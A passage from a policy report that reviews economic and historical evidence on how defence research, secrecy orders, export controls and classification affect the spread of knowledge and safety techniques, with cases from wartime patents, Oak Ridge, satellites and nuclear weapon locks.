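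Wars bring orders for weapons as well as research subsidies, so companies might do more research mainly because they expect to sell more aircraft. Moretti and colleagues concluded that these expected orders were not a major source of error. They checked this in several ways, for instance by allowing for other military spending and by looking for the same effect from defence money that did not go to company research.

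Some of this crowding in may not be diffusion. The economists suggest three reasons for it: a company may reuse a laboratory that a defence contract paid for, a contract may ease a shortage of cash, or other firms may learn something from the work. Only the third requires knowledge to reach anyone new.

Their international results are better evidence that knowledge spreads. When American defence spending raised public research in the chemical industry, private chemical research rose in Germany as well as in the United States. Either German firms learned something useful or they felt they had to keep up. Most countries in the data are American allies, though, so the estimates cannot show whether a rival such as Russia would have benefited too.

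Moretti and colleagues also warn that they did not compare defence research with other public research. Their results show that defence money can stimulate private work, but not whether money from a health agency or a science foundation would have stimulated more.

### Productivity after defence and civilian research

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, made that comparison for the United States. They recorded how much money Congress approved for research at the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation from 1947 to 2019. They found 257 large changes in this funding and read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn why each happened. They excluded 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra health research money in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the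 others had a long-term purpose, such as closing a supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union or reaching the moon.

The two economists then followed productivity, meaning how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital, for up to 15 years after each change. After increases in civilian research funding, productivity barely changed for several years and then slowly rose. For each 1 per cent that the new money added to the government's accumulated stock of research, productivity ended up about 0.2 per cent higher. Part of this gain came from roads, schools and other public works that expanded in the same period. After subtracting their effect, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that civilian government research earned society a return of 140 to 210 per cent. They credit it with about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War.

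No such long-run gain followed increases in defence research funding. In the main version of the analysis, productivity was higher from about two to eight years after an increase, but the gain then disappeared.

This is weaker evidence against defence research than it sounds. When Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated both kinds of research together, a 1 per cent increase in the government's research stock had these direct effects on productivity:

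| Source of the increase | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian research | +0.10% | +0.04% to +0.19% |
| Defence research | −0.07% | −0.27% to +0.40% |

The range for defence is wide enough to include both serious harm and a benefit larger than the best estimate for civilian research. The paper calls the defence results inconclusive.

Other work suggests a positive but smaller effect. According to Economics Observatory's *Can defence spending boost growth and productivity in the UK?*, the economists Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico found in 2025 that military research can add up to twice its cost to national output over time, though research in health, science and education typically adds more. Moretti and colleagues estimate that when American defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, after the September 11 attacks, it raised annual productivity growth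 by only 0.005 percentage points.

Defence research may do less for the wider economy because of secrecy, an explanation Fieldhouse and Mertens find plausible, or because the Pentagon funds a different kind of research. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, the late stage in which engineers turn known science into a particular product. Civilian increases put more into basic research, up to 32 cents per dollar, and sustained that funding for longer. Basic research such as a new theory of materials may help many industries, whereas the final design of a torpedo is useful mainly to torpedo builders. If the kind of research is the main reason, a defence agency that paid universities for basic research could benefit the economy about as much as a civilian one, as ARPA arguably did with computer networks.

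Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, provide some support for this. They divided American patents filed between 1950 and 2015 by who had paid for the work and who owned the result. Government-funded but privately owned patents made up 2 per cent of the total but accounted for about a fifth of the medium-term ups and downs in productivity. Within this group, patents funded by the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation had the strongest links to later growth, while those funded by the Defense Department had a weaker but statistically significant link. Universities and research institutes did better than companies.

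Patents that the government both funded and owned had little effect on average, although a few were very important. This matters for defence because the government owned nearly all the patents from Defense Department funding in 1950, but only about 20 per cent by 2015. The analysis shows which patents tended to precede growth, but it cannot prove that private ownership caused the difference. Agencies may have given up ownership of the inventions that had a commercial future. The analysis also seems to disagree with Schmid, who found that agency-owned military patents were cited as often as company-owned ones, although a patent can be cited without anyone putting the invention on the market.

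### Letting companies choose the problem

The studies so far treat all defence research alike. Howell and colleagues compared two ways the US Air Force has awarded small research contracts to small companies. Traditionally, it specified exactly what it wanted. One competition, for example, asked for a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added "open" competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the service might need.

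The researchers estimated the effect of an award by comparing companies just above and just below the Air Force's funding cut-off. Three officials score each proposal independently, and the budget determines how far down the ranking the money goes. Companies on either side of the cut-off are probably very similar, so a later difference between them is likely to come from the award. The main comparison covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before, and follows them until early 2023.

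| Outcome | Average among these firms | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the programme | about 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | about 7% | +12 points |
| At least one new patent | about 11% | +8.9 points |
| A patent that draws on an unusually wide range of fields | about 4% | +7 points |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though it was worth about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for an open award. It made a company more likely to win further awards from the same programme. Officials consider this a fault because some firms rely on these awards for income and never develop anything that the armed forces or civilians use.

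Open competitions also attracted different companies. Their applicants were more likely to have venture capital already and to come from places like Silicon Valley, so the better results may be due to better companies. Howell and colleagues think this does not fully explain the results. Open awards also helped companies that had earlier applied to conventional competitions. And when a conventional topic happened to be loosely worded, winning it did lead to more patenting.

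Their explanation is that the Air Force cannot ask for something it doesn't know exists. A company already developing a product for private customers can show how it might serve the military, and the prospect of a large contract then persuades investors to back it. Minuteman and Apollo played a similar role for chip makers, except that the company now writes the specification.

The wording of the Air Force's request mattered more here than the military source of the money. Both kinds of award came from the same service and went through the same review process, sometimes with the same reviewers. Congress thought well enough of open topics to require every part of the Defense Department that runs such a programme to offer them from 2022.

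This evidence has limits. None of the projects was classified, so it covers only the defence research whose findings can spread most easily. Patents and investment give some indication of effects on the civilian economy, but military contracts measure how well technology moves into the armed forces. The researchers' example of success is Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software that won its first federal contract through an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Its growth shows that a newcomer can enter the defence market quickly, but provides little evidence about whether civilians can use what the company learned.

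### China's attempt to merge the two channels

American officials try to build links between largely separate military and civilian research systems, while China's government wants to merge the two. Chinese leaders have encouraged cooperation between civilian and military industry since Deng Xiaoping's time, and Xi Jinping has made it a national strategy called military-civil fusion.

The strategy requires ministries, provinces and state-owned companies to plan for military and civilian uses together. It calls on them to open military purchasing to private firms, share laboratories and test sites, and move defence technology into civilian industry. It works mostly through plans, subsidies and contracts, and a company that never seeks military work may have little to do with it, although Americans sometimes describe it as an order to every Chinese company to hand its technology to the army.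 Other laws do compel cooperation, notably a 2017 law that obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, examined 2,857 award notices for AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Established state defence companies and research institutes still led, but newer private technology firms and civilian universities also won contracts. Military-civil fusion therefore seems to have added suppliers without displacing the old ones. The researchers could only count published notices, and the most sensitive contracts may go to a narrower group.

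Some American politicians fear that China has an "authoritarian advantage" because its government can order the military and civilian sectors to work together, while the American government has to persuade them. Raymond Wang's *Guns and butter* (2025) tests this with all 116,097 defence-related patents published between 2012 and 2022 and still active. Wang counted the civilian patents that these defence patents cite, which shows knowledge moving into defence, and the civilian patents that cite them, which shows it moving out. The count includes only citations within the same country.

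China generated large knowledge flows, but inefficiently. Wang concludes that claims of an authoritarian advantage should be qualified, and that the United States would keep a lasting lead if the trends continued, especially because its defence companies can draw on an advanced civilian technology base.

Wang describes the measure as noisy. It is also hard to compare across countries. American law requires applicants to disclose the relevant earlier work they know of, and their patents tend to have long lists of citations, so some of the apparent difference between countries may come from disclosure rules. The study also leaves out citations that cross borders, so it does not measure how much Chinese weapons makers learn from American civilian research, which may matter more for safety than what they learn from Chinese civilian research.

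The forecast may already be out of date, because it depends on a strong American lead in civilian technology and its patent data end in 2022. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues in *China Isn't Just Spending More on Innovation, It's Getting Better at Innovation* (2026) that China's advanced industries now get more innovation from the same resources. A July 2026 study by the economist Josh Lerner and colleagues, reported in Ostertag's *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier* (2026), found that Chinese patents in several important fields are closer to the latest science than American ones. Universities filed 27 per cent of the Chinese patents and only 3.3 per cent of the American ones. Neither source measures the flow of knowledge into weapons, but if China's civilian research is now this strong, even an inefficient policy of military-civil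 fusion has more research to draw on.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Schmid counted citations, which trace the spread of ideas; Moretti and colleagues measured private research spending; and Fieldhouse and Mertens measured productivity. All of their findings could be right. For example, a new radar could inspire later radars and lead its maker to spend more on research without making the average business more productive.

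Timing explains part of the rest. Moretti and colleagues relate private research spending to public funding from the year before. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find that private research spending rises at first, by up to 85 cents for each defence dollar after about five years, but it later falls to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. An analysis that looks only a year ahead would capture only the rise. It may also matter that Fieldhouse and Mertens study the whole economy. If defence projects draw engineers out of other industries, the loss shows up in national figures but is easy to miss in a comparison between industries.

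Even 15 years may be too short. The microwave oven and the internet both took longer than that to reach ordinary users, so a method that stops after 15 years would record them as failures.

The studies also differ in how much secret work they include. The patents Schmid studied and the Air Force's small contracts were all public, and knowledge from them spread reasonably well, at least when the Air Force asked open questions. Congress's defence budgets also pay for secret projects, and the long-run gain from those budgets is hard to find. This could mean that classification is the main obstacle, but it could also mean that late-stage development is, because the budgets contain a lot of that as well. Nobody has yet compared secret and open defence projects at the same stage of research, and doing so would require access to the secret ones.

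The statistics only modestly support the idea that a military channel slows the spread of knowledge. The evidence that civilian research yields benefits is much stronger than the evidence that defence research does not. Differences within the military channel, such as who defines the problem and whether the work is basic or applied, may be as large as the difference between military and civilian funding.

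A more basic gap for estimating the safeguard lead is that none of these studies separates safety techniques from dangerous capabilities. They count a method for preventing accidental explosions and a method for causing larger ones in the same total. Even a perfect measure of the average rate would leave both *s* and *c* unknown, because a channel could speed up one and slow down the other without changing the average.

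The measures would also miss many of the events that matter most. A safety technique that prevents a disaster may add almost nothing to productivity in an ordinary year. If a criminal gang learns to exploit a software flaw, that won't appear in patents, citations or the research spending reported to the OECD. The time scales also differ. Civilian research took roughly 8 to 15 years to show up clearly in productivity, while Anthropic expected its competitors to match its hacking model within a year.

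## What secrecy orders and export lists do

Secret defence projects are often also late-stage projects, so budget figures cannot show how much secrecy by itself holds back later work. Wartime patents provide better evidence. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered that about 11,200 patent applications be kept secret, and in late 1945 it released nearly all of them at once. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that release to estimate how secrecy affects later inventions.

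### Wartime secrecy orders

In July 1940, Congress gave the Patent Office the power to issue secrecy orders, reviving a law from the First World War. An applicant who received an order got no patent and faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for disclosing the invention. The applicant could not appeal, but could offer the invention to the government and seek payment later.

Secrecy orders were easier to impose than to lift. Patent examiners sent anything related to defence to reviewers from four agencies, and a request from any one of the four was enough to impose an order. Lifting it required all four to agree, which could take two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order in place.

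Roughly one application in 25 became secret. In cryptography, radar and synthetic rubber, the share passed 60 per cent in the peak year.

Comparing secret patents directly with open ones would be misleading, because the reviewers picked out important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year, which could be misread as evidence that secrecy helps an invention spread.

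Gross worked around the problem by using filing dates. Most of the orders ended at the same time, so an application from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from spring 1945 for only a few months. Secret applications from 1940 waited about two and a half years longer for a patent than open ones in the same field, while those from 1945 had no clear extra delay. If secrecy discourages later work, early secret patents should do worse relative to open patents from the same period than late ones do.

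The table, calculated from Gross's estimates, compares secret patents with similar patents that reviewers considered but left open. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, in the chance of receiving at least one citation by 1979. Contractors are organisations that did research for the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the main wartime research agency.

| Year of filing | Non-contractors | Contractors |
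|---|---|---|
| 1940 | −6.5 | +4.8 |
| 1941 | −3.9 | −0.2 |
| 1942 | −1.7 | +3.2 |
| 1943 | +2.1 | +0.8 |
| 1944 | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| 1945 | +6.4 | +3.2 |

For non-contractors the difference moved by 12.9 points between 1940 and 1945. About 86 per cent of patents in this group received at least one citation, so the secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those from 1940:

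12.9 ÷ 86 = 0.15

The margin of error is wide, from about 4 to 22 points. The figure for 1945 is probably positive because the reviewers were good at identifying important inventions, an effect that becomes visible when the secrecy is short.

Contractors' patents show no such trend. Gross detected no effect of secrecy on them or on all the patents pooled together, so the finding depends on separating the two groups. There was good reason to expect the groups to differ, because contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary of an earlier draft, reports that they sometimes received permission. That draft found a weaker effect for contractors rather than none.

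Two further checks support Gross's reading. Patents that reviewers considered but left open show no similar trend, so military interest alone does not explain the trend. Secrecy also did not change how often owners cited their own secret patents in later ones, presumably because they already knew the contents.

Secrecy therefore seems mainly to have cut off outsiders. The owner of an invention could still build on it, as could some people in the war effort, but an unconnected company could not. This complicates the safeguard lead, because *s*, the time until other developers adopt a safety technique, may be short for developers with clearance and years longer for everyone else. If a classified AI safeguard spread in the same way, the average delay would depend heavily on which developers had clearance.

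### A missing generation of inventions

The lost citations were concentrated among patents filed three or four years after the secret one. The difference fades in later patents, so the secret ideas were not permanently lost. Gross describes a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions that others would probably have made in the 1940s if they had known about the earlier ones. The loss also fell mostly on modest inventions. Long secrecy made a patent less likely to receive one or two citations but had no detectable effect on whether it received many.

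The Patent Office only began printing citations in 1947, so citations don't capture earlier inventions that built on these patents. Gross therefore also counted how many later patent titles used new technical words from the titles of wartime patents. Words from patents with long secrecy spread less, as expected. This evidence is weaker, because fewer than 100 of the 1,143 new words came from secret patents.

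Some companies responded by leaving the field. In 1946–50, a non-contractor whose wartime applications in one field had all become secret was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in that field than a similar firm with hardly any secret applications, and it was still about 25 points less likely in the late 1950s. These firms may have gone on inventing and kept the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks it more likely that they cut or redirected their research, because small firms reacted most strongly and large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets. Contractors, who had a government customer, showed no clear change.

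Secrecy also delayed sales. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles and searched for them in the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence covers only one company, and other firms may have sold equivalent products under different names.

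The programme appears to have worked as a security measure. Before 1945, new words from secret patents (Gross gives "radar" and "fission" as examples) were no more common in books and open patents than other new words. Their use then jumped and stayed high. The use of words from patents that reviewers had considered but left open did not jump.

This is good evidence that the content stayed out of public view, but weaker evidence that the secrecy orders kept it there, because wartime censorship and ordinary military classification were also in force. It also cannot show what foreign governments learned by other means, and Soviet spies obtained a great deal from the most secret programme. Such orders work best against people who rely on publications, and may do little against a state with agents inside the laboratory.

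The results also do not show how much the programme harmed the country as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross thinks the total effect on invention may have been limited, but had no clean comparison group to test this.

The Patent Office can still issue secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. An order lasts a year unless an agency renews it, and the applicant can appeal. The office issued 1,171 new orders between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications. In 2012 it asked for comments on a proposal to extend secrecy to economically important inventions. Companies and lawyers objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and might drive research away from the American patent system.

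### Oak Ridge and the danger of not knowing

Secrecy can also keep information from people inside a programme. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, strictly applied compartmentalisation, a rule that even cleared staff see only what their own task requires. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was the main exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly scientific meetings. Hawkins (1961) explains in the laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History*, that free discussion was indispensable because the work involved difficult problems, many of which nobody could anticipate until it was well under way. Many of the scientists had worked on other war projects and were convinced that subdividing information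 did harm. Their views strengthened the Army's case for putting the laboratory on a remote mesa, where people could talk to one another but not easily to anyone else.

Staff at the Oak Ridge plants in Tennessee, which enriched the uranium, had no such freedom. Senior staff knew they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb worked. Most people below them did not even know about the uranium. Richard Feynman, then a physicist in his twenties at Los Alamos, later described what followed.

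According to Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below*, the trouble was discovered by accident. Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of enriched uranium wrong, and the Army reluctantly let the physicist Emilio Segrè go there from Los Alamos to help. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way. They said yes, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode. This alarmed them, and the Army took their alarm as proof that outsiders should not have told them anything.

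The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at once. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium atoms, so a chain reaction in solution needs far less uranium, perhaps a hundredth as much by Feynman's rough figure. The people who judged the plant safe did not know this, and the rules discouraged visits from those who did.

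Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain. Feynman toured the plant and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because boxes of uranium were stored on both sides of the same wall and Segrè had noticed only those on one side. The remedy was simply to space the boxes out and add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons.

An Army colonel then asked Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman refused, arguing that nobody could follow them without understanding them. He said Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel agreed. The staff set up groups to do their own calculations, and the engineers redesigned the new plant so that a single stuck valve could not cause a dangerous build-up.

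Feynman had a point, because a worker could obey a limit on the number of boxes in one room and still create a hazard with the boxes in the room next door. Someone who knows that neutrons pass through walls can spot the problem without a rule for it.

Feynman told this decades later as a funny story, so it needs checking. *Searching for a response* (2019), by historians of physics, confirms that Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to prevent an accidental chain reaction. It attributes the danger to inexpert technicians, which fits Feynman's version if they were inexpert because of secrecy. *How a 26 year old physicist may have saved Oak Ridge*, a local account from Explore Oak Ridge that draws on James Gleick's biography of Feynman, describes drums of 300 to 3,000 gallons in potentially unsafe arrangements. It credits Feynman with discovering them, while Feynman credits Segrè with raising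 the alarm.

Feynman's claim that the plant would have blown up is probably too strong. A chain reaction in a solution usually produces heat and a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby, not a bomb-like explosion. Such an accident happened in June 1958, when enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, and the chain reaction irradiated eight workers. Oak Ridge had had its own experts for years by then. According to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, a research group there began studying in late 1945 how much of its uranium compounds the enrichment equipment could safely hold.

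Feynman also thought that compartmentalisation slowed ordinary work. At Los Alamos, young Army technicians ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months, which was nine times as fast. The explanation was not the only change, because Feynman had also replaced a supervisor who had stopped supervising, and the group had learned to run several problems through the machines at once. But the technicians invented some of these improvements themselves, and Feynman believed they did so because they finally understood the work.

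In the patent study, secrecy delayed people who might have built on an invention. At Oak Ridge, it kept a safety technique from the people in most danger, who worked on the same project and had no intention of helping an enemy.

### Satellites on the munitions list

A government can restrict a technology without classifying it. The United States keeps two main export lists. The Commerce Department's list covers dual-use goods, and the State Department's Munitions List is meant for weapons and military equipment. When an item moves from one list to the other, its makers have to follow different rules even though the item has not changed.

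The rules for munitions are much stricter. Nearly every export needs a licence, even to an ally. Showing technical data to a foreign engineer counts as an export, even if the engineer works in California. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models similarly applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. If a European satellite contains an American component from the Munitions List, however small, its maker needs American permission to sell it to a third country. The Commerce Department's rules usually require no such permission for a foreign product with only a modest share of controlled American content.

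In March 1996 President Clinton decided to move commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list, and the change took effect that autumn. A month before the decision, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral had crashed moments after lift-off. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American manufacturer, helped review the accident. Members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice would help China build more reliable missiles, which have much in common with satellite launchers. Congress ordered satellites back onto the Munitions List from March 1999. A House committee under Christopher Cox concluded that the companies had passed on useful know-how without the required licences, and both later paid multimillion-dollar settlements.

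Congress was worried about advice on how to find and correct the cause of an accident. Such advice improves safety in a civilian launch programme and also makes weapons more dependable in a missile programme. Congress responded by restricting the satellites and their parts as well as the advice.

American manufacturers then lost a large part of the market. Estimates vary depending on whether they use orders or revenue, but they generally put the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 60 to 80 per cent in the late 1990s and 40 to 50 per cent in the mid-2000s. In a government survey, American space companies blamed export controls for more than $2 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

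How much of this the rule caused is disputed. The companies that supplied the estimates wanted looser controls. The telecommunications boom collapsed at about the same time, and two large satellite-telephone ventures went bankrupt. European manufacturers had also merged into stronger firms, and the weak euro made their satellites cheaper for foreign buyers. The rule did not prevent a recovery, since Loral won many of the world's orders for large communications satellites around 2010, when these satellites were still legally munitions.

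The behaviour of foreign suppliers is better evidence, because some designed products specifically to escape the rule. Alcatel Alenia Space, a Franco-Italian manufacturer that later became Thales Alenia Space, advertised satellites as free of American munitions parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them from the mid-2000s onwards. Buyers could use a cheap Chinese launcher without US government approval, and American component makers lost customers who had no connection to China.

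Avoiding American parts proved harder than advertised. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American electronics company, agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that it had exported controlled components without the proper licences. Some of those components had gone into satellites of this kind, and Thales Alenia Space withdrew the product line. Meanwhile, China had begun selling its own complete satellites, including one launched for Nigeria in 2007 and one for Venezuela in 2008.

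In 2012 the Defense and State Departments advised Congress that most communications satellites could leave the Munitions List without harming national security. Congress allowed the change, and most commercial satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014. The most sensitive types stayed on the Munitions List, and the ban on sending American satellites to China for launch remained. It is hard to tell whether American manufacturers recovered as a result, because SpaceX soon began building thousands of satellites for its own network and transformed the industry.

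An export list slows a rival only while the rival has no other supplier. US restrictions on satellite exports gave European firms a reason to become that supplier. The restrictions may have denied China some American know-how, a benefit that is hard to measure, but they also hurt sales to allies who posed no danger.

### Secret from birth or open by default

A secrecy order or a listing requires an official to decide that something needs control, but American law restricts information about nuclear weapons automatically. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of material for them and the use of that material to generate energy. Under a rule lawyers call "born secret", such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the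 government removes it from the category.

The rule can cover private research that no agency has funded. It allowed the United States to classify details of Silex's laser enrichment process, although the work had begun as a private venture. Information stays secret unless an official acts to release it, so the burden is on whoever wants to publish.

The limits of the Restricted Data rule remain uncertain. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing similar information, so no higher court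 ruled on whether the rule is constitutional. The law could punish Morland for publishing, but it could not stop other people from working out the same answer, just as British intelligence's secrecy did not stop academics from rediscovering its cryptographic methods.

Federally funded fundamental research is open by default. A 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, set this rule after several years of conflict between the Reagan administration and universities. In 1982, for example, the Defense Department objected at short notice to papers at an engineering conference in San Diego, and their authors withdrew about 100 of them. That year, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, but very little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

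The directive addresses the uncertainty such episodes create. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Agencies must decide whether to classify research before they fund it, so researchers know the conditions before they start. An official who later becomes worried about an unclassified paper is not supposed to create a milder form of secrecy for it.

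Statutes, including the Atomic Energy Act and the export control laws, override the directive. University work does not automatically count as fundamental research. In 2008, a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, of export violations. He had given graduate students from China and Iran access to controlled technical data while working on an Air Force contract to develop drone technology.

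The Atomic Energy Act's default of secrecy can keep a harmless finding secret because nobody has got round to releasing it, while NSDD-189's default of openness can let a dangerous one be published because nobody foresaw it when the grant began. The second mistake is harder to correct, since a government can release a secret later but cannot recall a published paper. That is a reason to default to secrecy where a leak could be catastrophic and few outsiders need the information. Secrecy is a poor default for a safety technique that thousands of engineers should be using.

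### The Pentagon's 2026 classification pilot

Between these extremes, officials still decide case by case what to classify, and the Pentagon is dissatisfied with this process. In a memo dated 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools that help classify and declassify documents. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Air Force developed the system, called the Automated Classification Management Environment. A small version must be running within 180 days. If it succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, the first decisions that a piece of information is secret. Specially designated officials have traditionally made these decisions.

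Feinberg's reasons are much like the scientists' complaints at Los Alamos. In a passage of the memo quoted by ExecutiveGov, he blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications, which make it harder for military systems to work together and slow innovation "by trapping vital data in stovepipes". He also argues that slow release of information erodes public trust.

According to an Air Force notice to industry in August, hundreds of officials have the authority to classify information that was not classified before, and they work with old software and outdated guidance. The notice listed high error rates and frequent overclassification, which means making information more secret than it needs to be. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If each reviewer got through 500 pages a day, 250 days a year, clearing it would take 1,120 reviewers a full year.

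AI could read the pages faster, but whether it would release more of them depends on how the Pentagon sets it up. The wartime patent reviewers erred toward secrecy because they faced no consequences for keeping an unnecessary secret, while a leak could have been a disaster. A system trained on decades of such decisions might reproduce their caution. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

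Faster release has risks of its own. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both over- and underclassification, but could also make mistakes faster. Wallin also warned that an adversary can combine harmless-looking documents to work out something sensitive. Human or automated reviewers that check one page at a time will miss this unless they also track everything the department has already released.

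## How safety techniques leave military programmes

For a safety technique to spread beyond a military programme, someone outside must want it, understand it and be able to install it, so declassifying a document is not enough. Historical records show when these steps happened for several military techniques. Some techniques became public immediately, while the British government kept one secret for almost 28 years.

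### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon cannot arm until someone enters the right code, so a thief or rogue officer cannot set it off as designed. The earliest PALs were electromechanical and had codes of a few digits. Later ones have longer codes and disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. Engineers also bury them deep in the warhead, so that anyone trying to cut around the lock would wreck parts the weapon needs.

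The idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons gained support after a tour of NATO bases in December 1960. Members of Congress and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, developed a lock called a permissive action link (PAL). In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

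Six months later, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly because he hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had an interest in the Soviet Union keeping firm control of its weapons. The United States shared what the locks did and the principle behind them, but kept back the circuits, the codes and how engineers fitted a lock into a particular warhead.

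The Soviet Union did develop its own locks. But its leaders already had strong reasons to keep control over their officers, so it is hard to know how much the American hint contributed.

Countries with access to the technology did not always use it. Since 1958 Britain had known more about American warheads than any other country, but it did not fit coded locks to its own bombs. When a government adviser proposed such controls in the 1960s, the Royal Navy objected to any suggestion that senior officers might disobey orders. The Royal Air Force's last nuclear bombs, which left service in 1998, could be armed with only a simple key.

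### Why complex techniques are harder to share

By the 1990s the United States had become less willing to share PALs. The Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request for them, reportedly because they might reveal too much about American warheads. After 2001, Pakistan received helicopters, night-vision equipment and training to protect its arsenal, but no PALs.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attributes the change mainly to the technology itself. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), he argues that a government can pass on a simple safety technique by describing it. Engineers in the other country can build their own version of an early PAL once they hear what it does. A modern PAL is part of the warhead. Building one takes tacit knowledge, such as how to test the lock without damaging the weapon, so scientists from the two countries would have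 to work together.

Working closely together puts both countries' secrets at risk. The donor may reveal how its warheads work or how to defeat its locks. The recipient may expose weak points in its own arsenal, and may suspect that the donor has hidden an off switch in the equipment. Ding therefore expects complex safety technology to pass only between countries whose weapons scientists already work together and have settled habits about what they may discuss.

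Ding compares four cases:

| Recipient | Technology | Contact between weapons scientists | What the United States passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple locks | Very little | The idea, in public |
| Russia, from the early 1990s | Complex warhead safety and security | Close, and growing since the late 1980s | Methods and equipment, through joint work |
| China, 1990s | Complex locks and warhead security | Recent and limited | Some help with protecting nuclear material, no PALs |
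| Pakistan, after its 1998 tests | Complex locks | Almost none | Training and physical security, no PALs |

In 1962, a speech was enough to share a nuclear safety technique with the Soviet Union. In the 1990s, American and Russian scientists worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material. They agreed security rules in advance and discussed general methods instead of particular weapon designs.

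A government may help a rival only when relations are good enough for it to survive criticism at home. This alternative explanation fits the end of the Chinese exchange but not the Soviet case. The Chinese exchange collapsed in 1999 after the Cox committee accused China of stealing warhead designs. But McNaughton spoke two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when relations with Moscow were far worse than relations with Beijing in the mid-1990s.

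The two explanations overlap, however. Sharing PALs with the Soviet Union was politically easy because the technique was simple enough to explain in a speech. Years of visits between weapons laboratories give critics much more to attack. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer that was eager to learn and the United States as the leader in every area the two countries worked on. Critics could easily portray such an uneven exchange as a gift to China.

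Washington's fear of helping nuclear weapons to spread is another rival explanation. It may well explain the case of Pakistan, which never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but so could Pakistan's near-total lack of contact with American weapons laboratories. It cannot explain why Russia received more help than China, because both already had arsenals and the treaty recognises both as nuclear powers.

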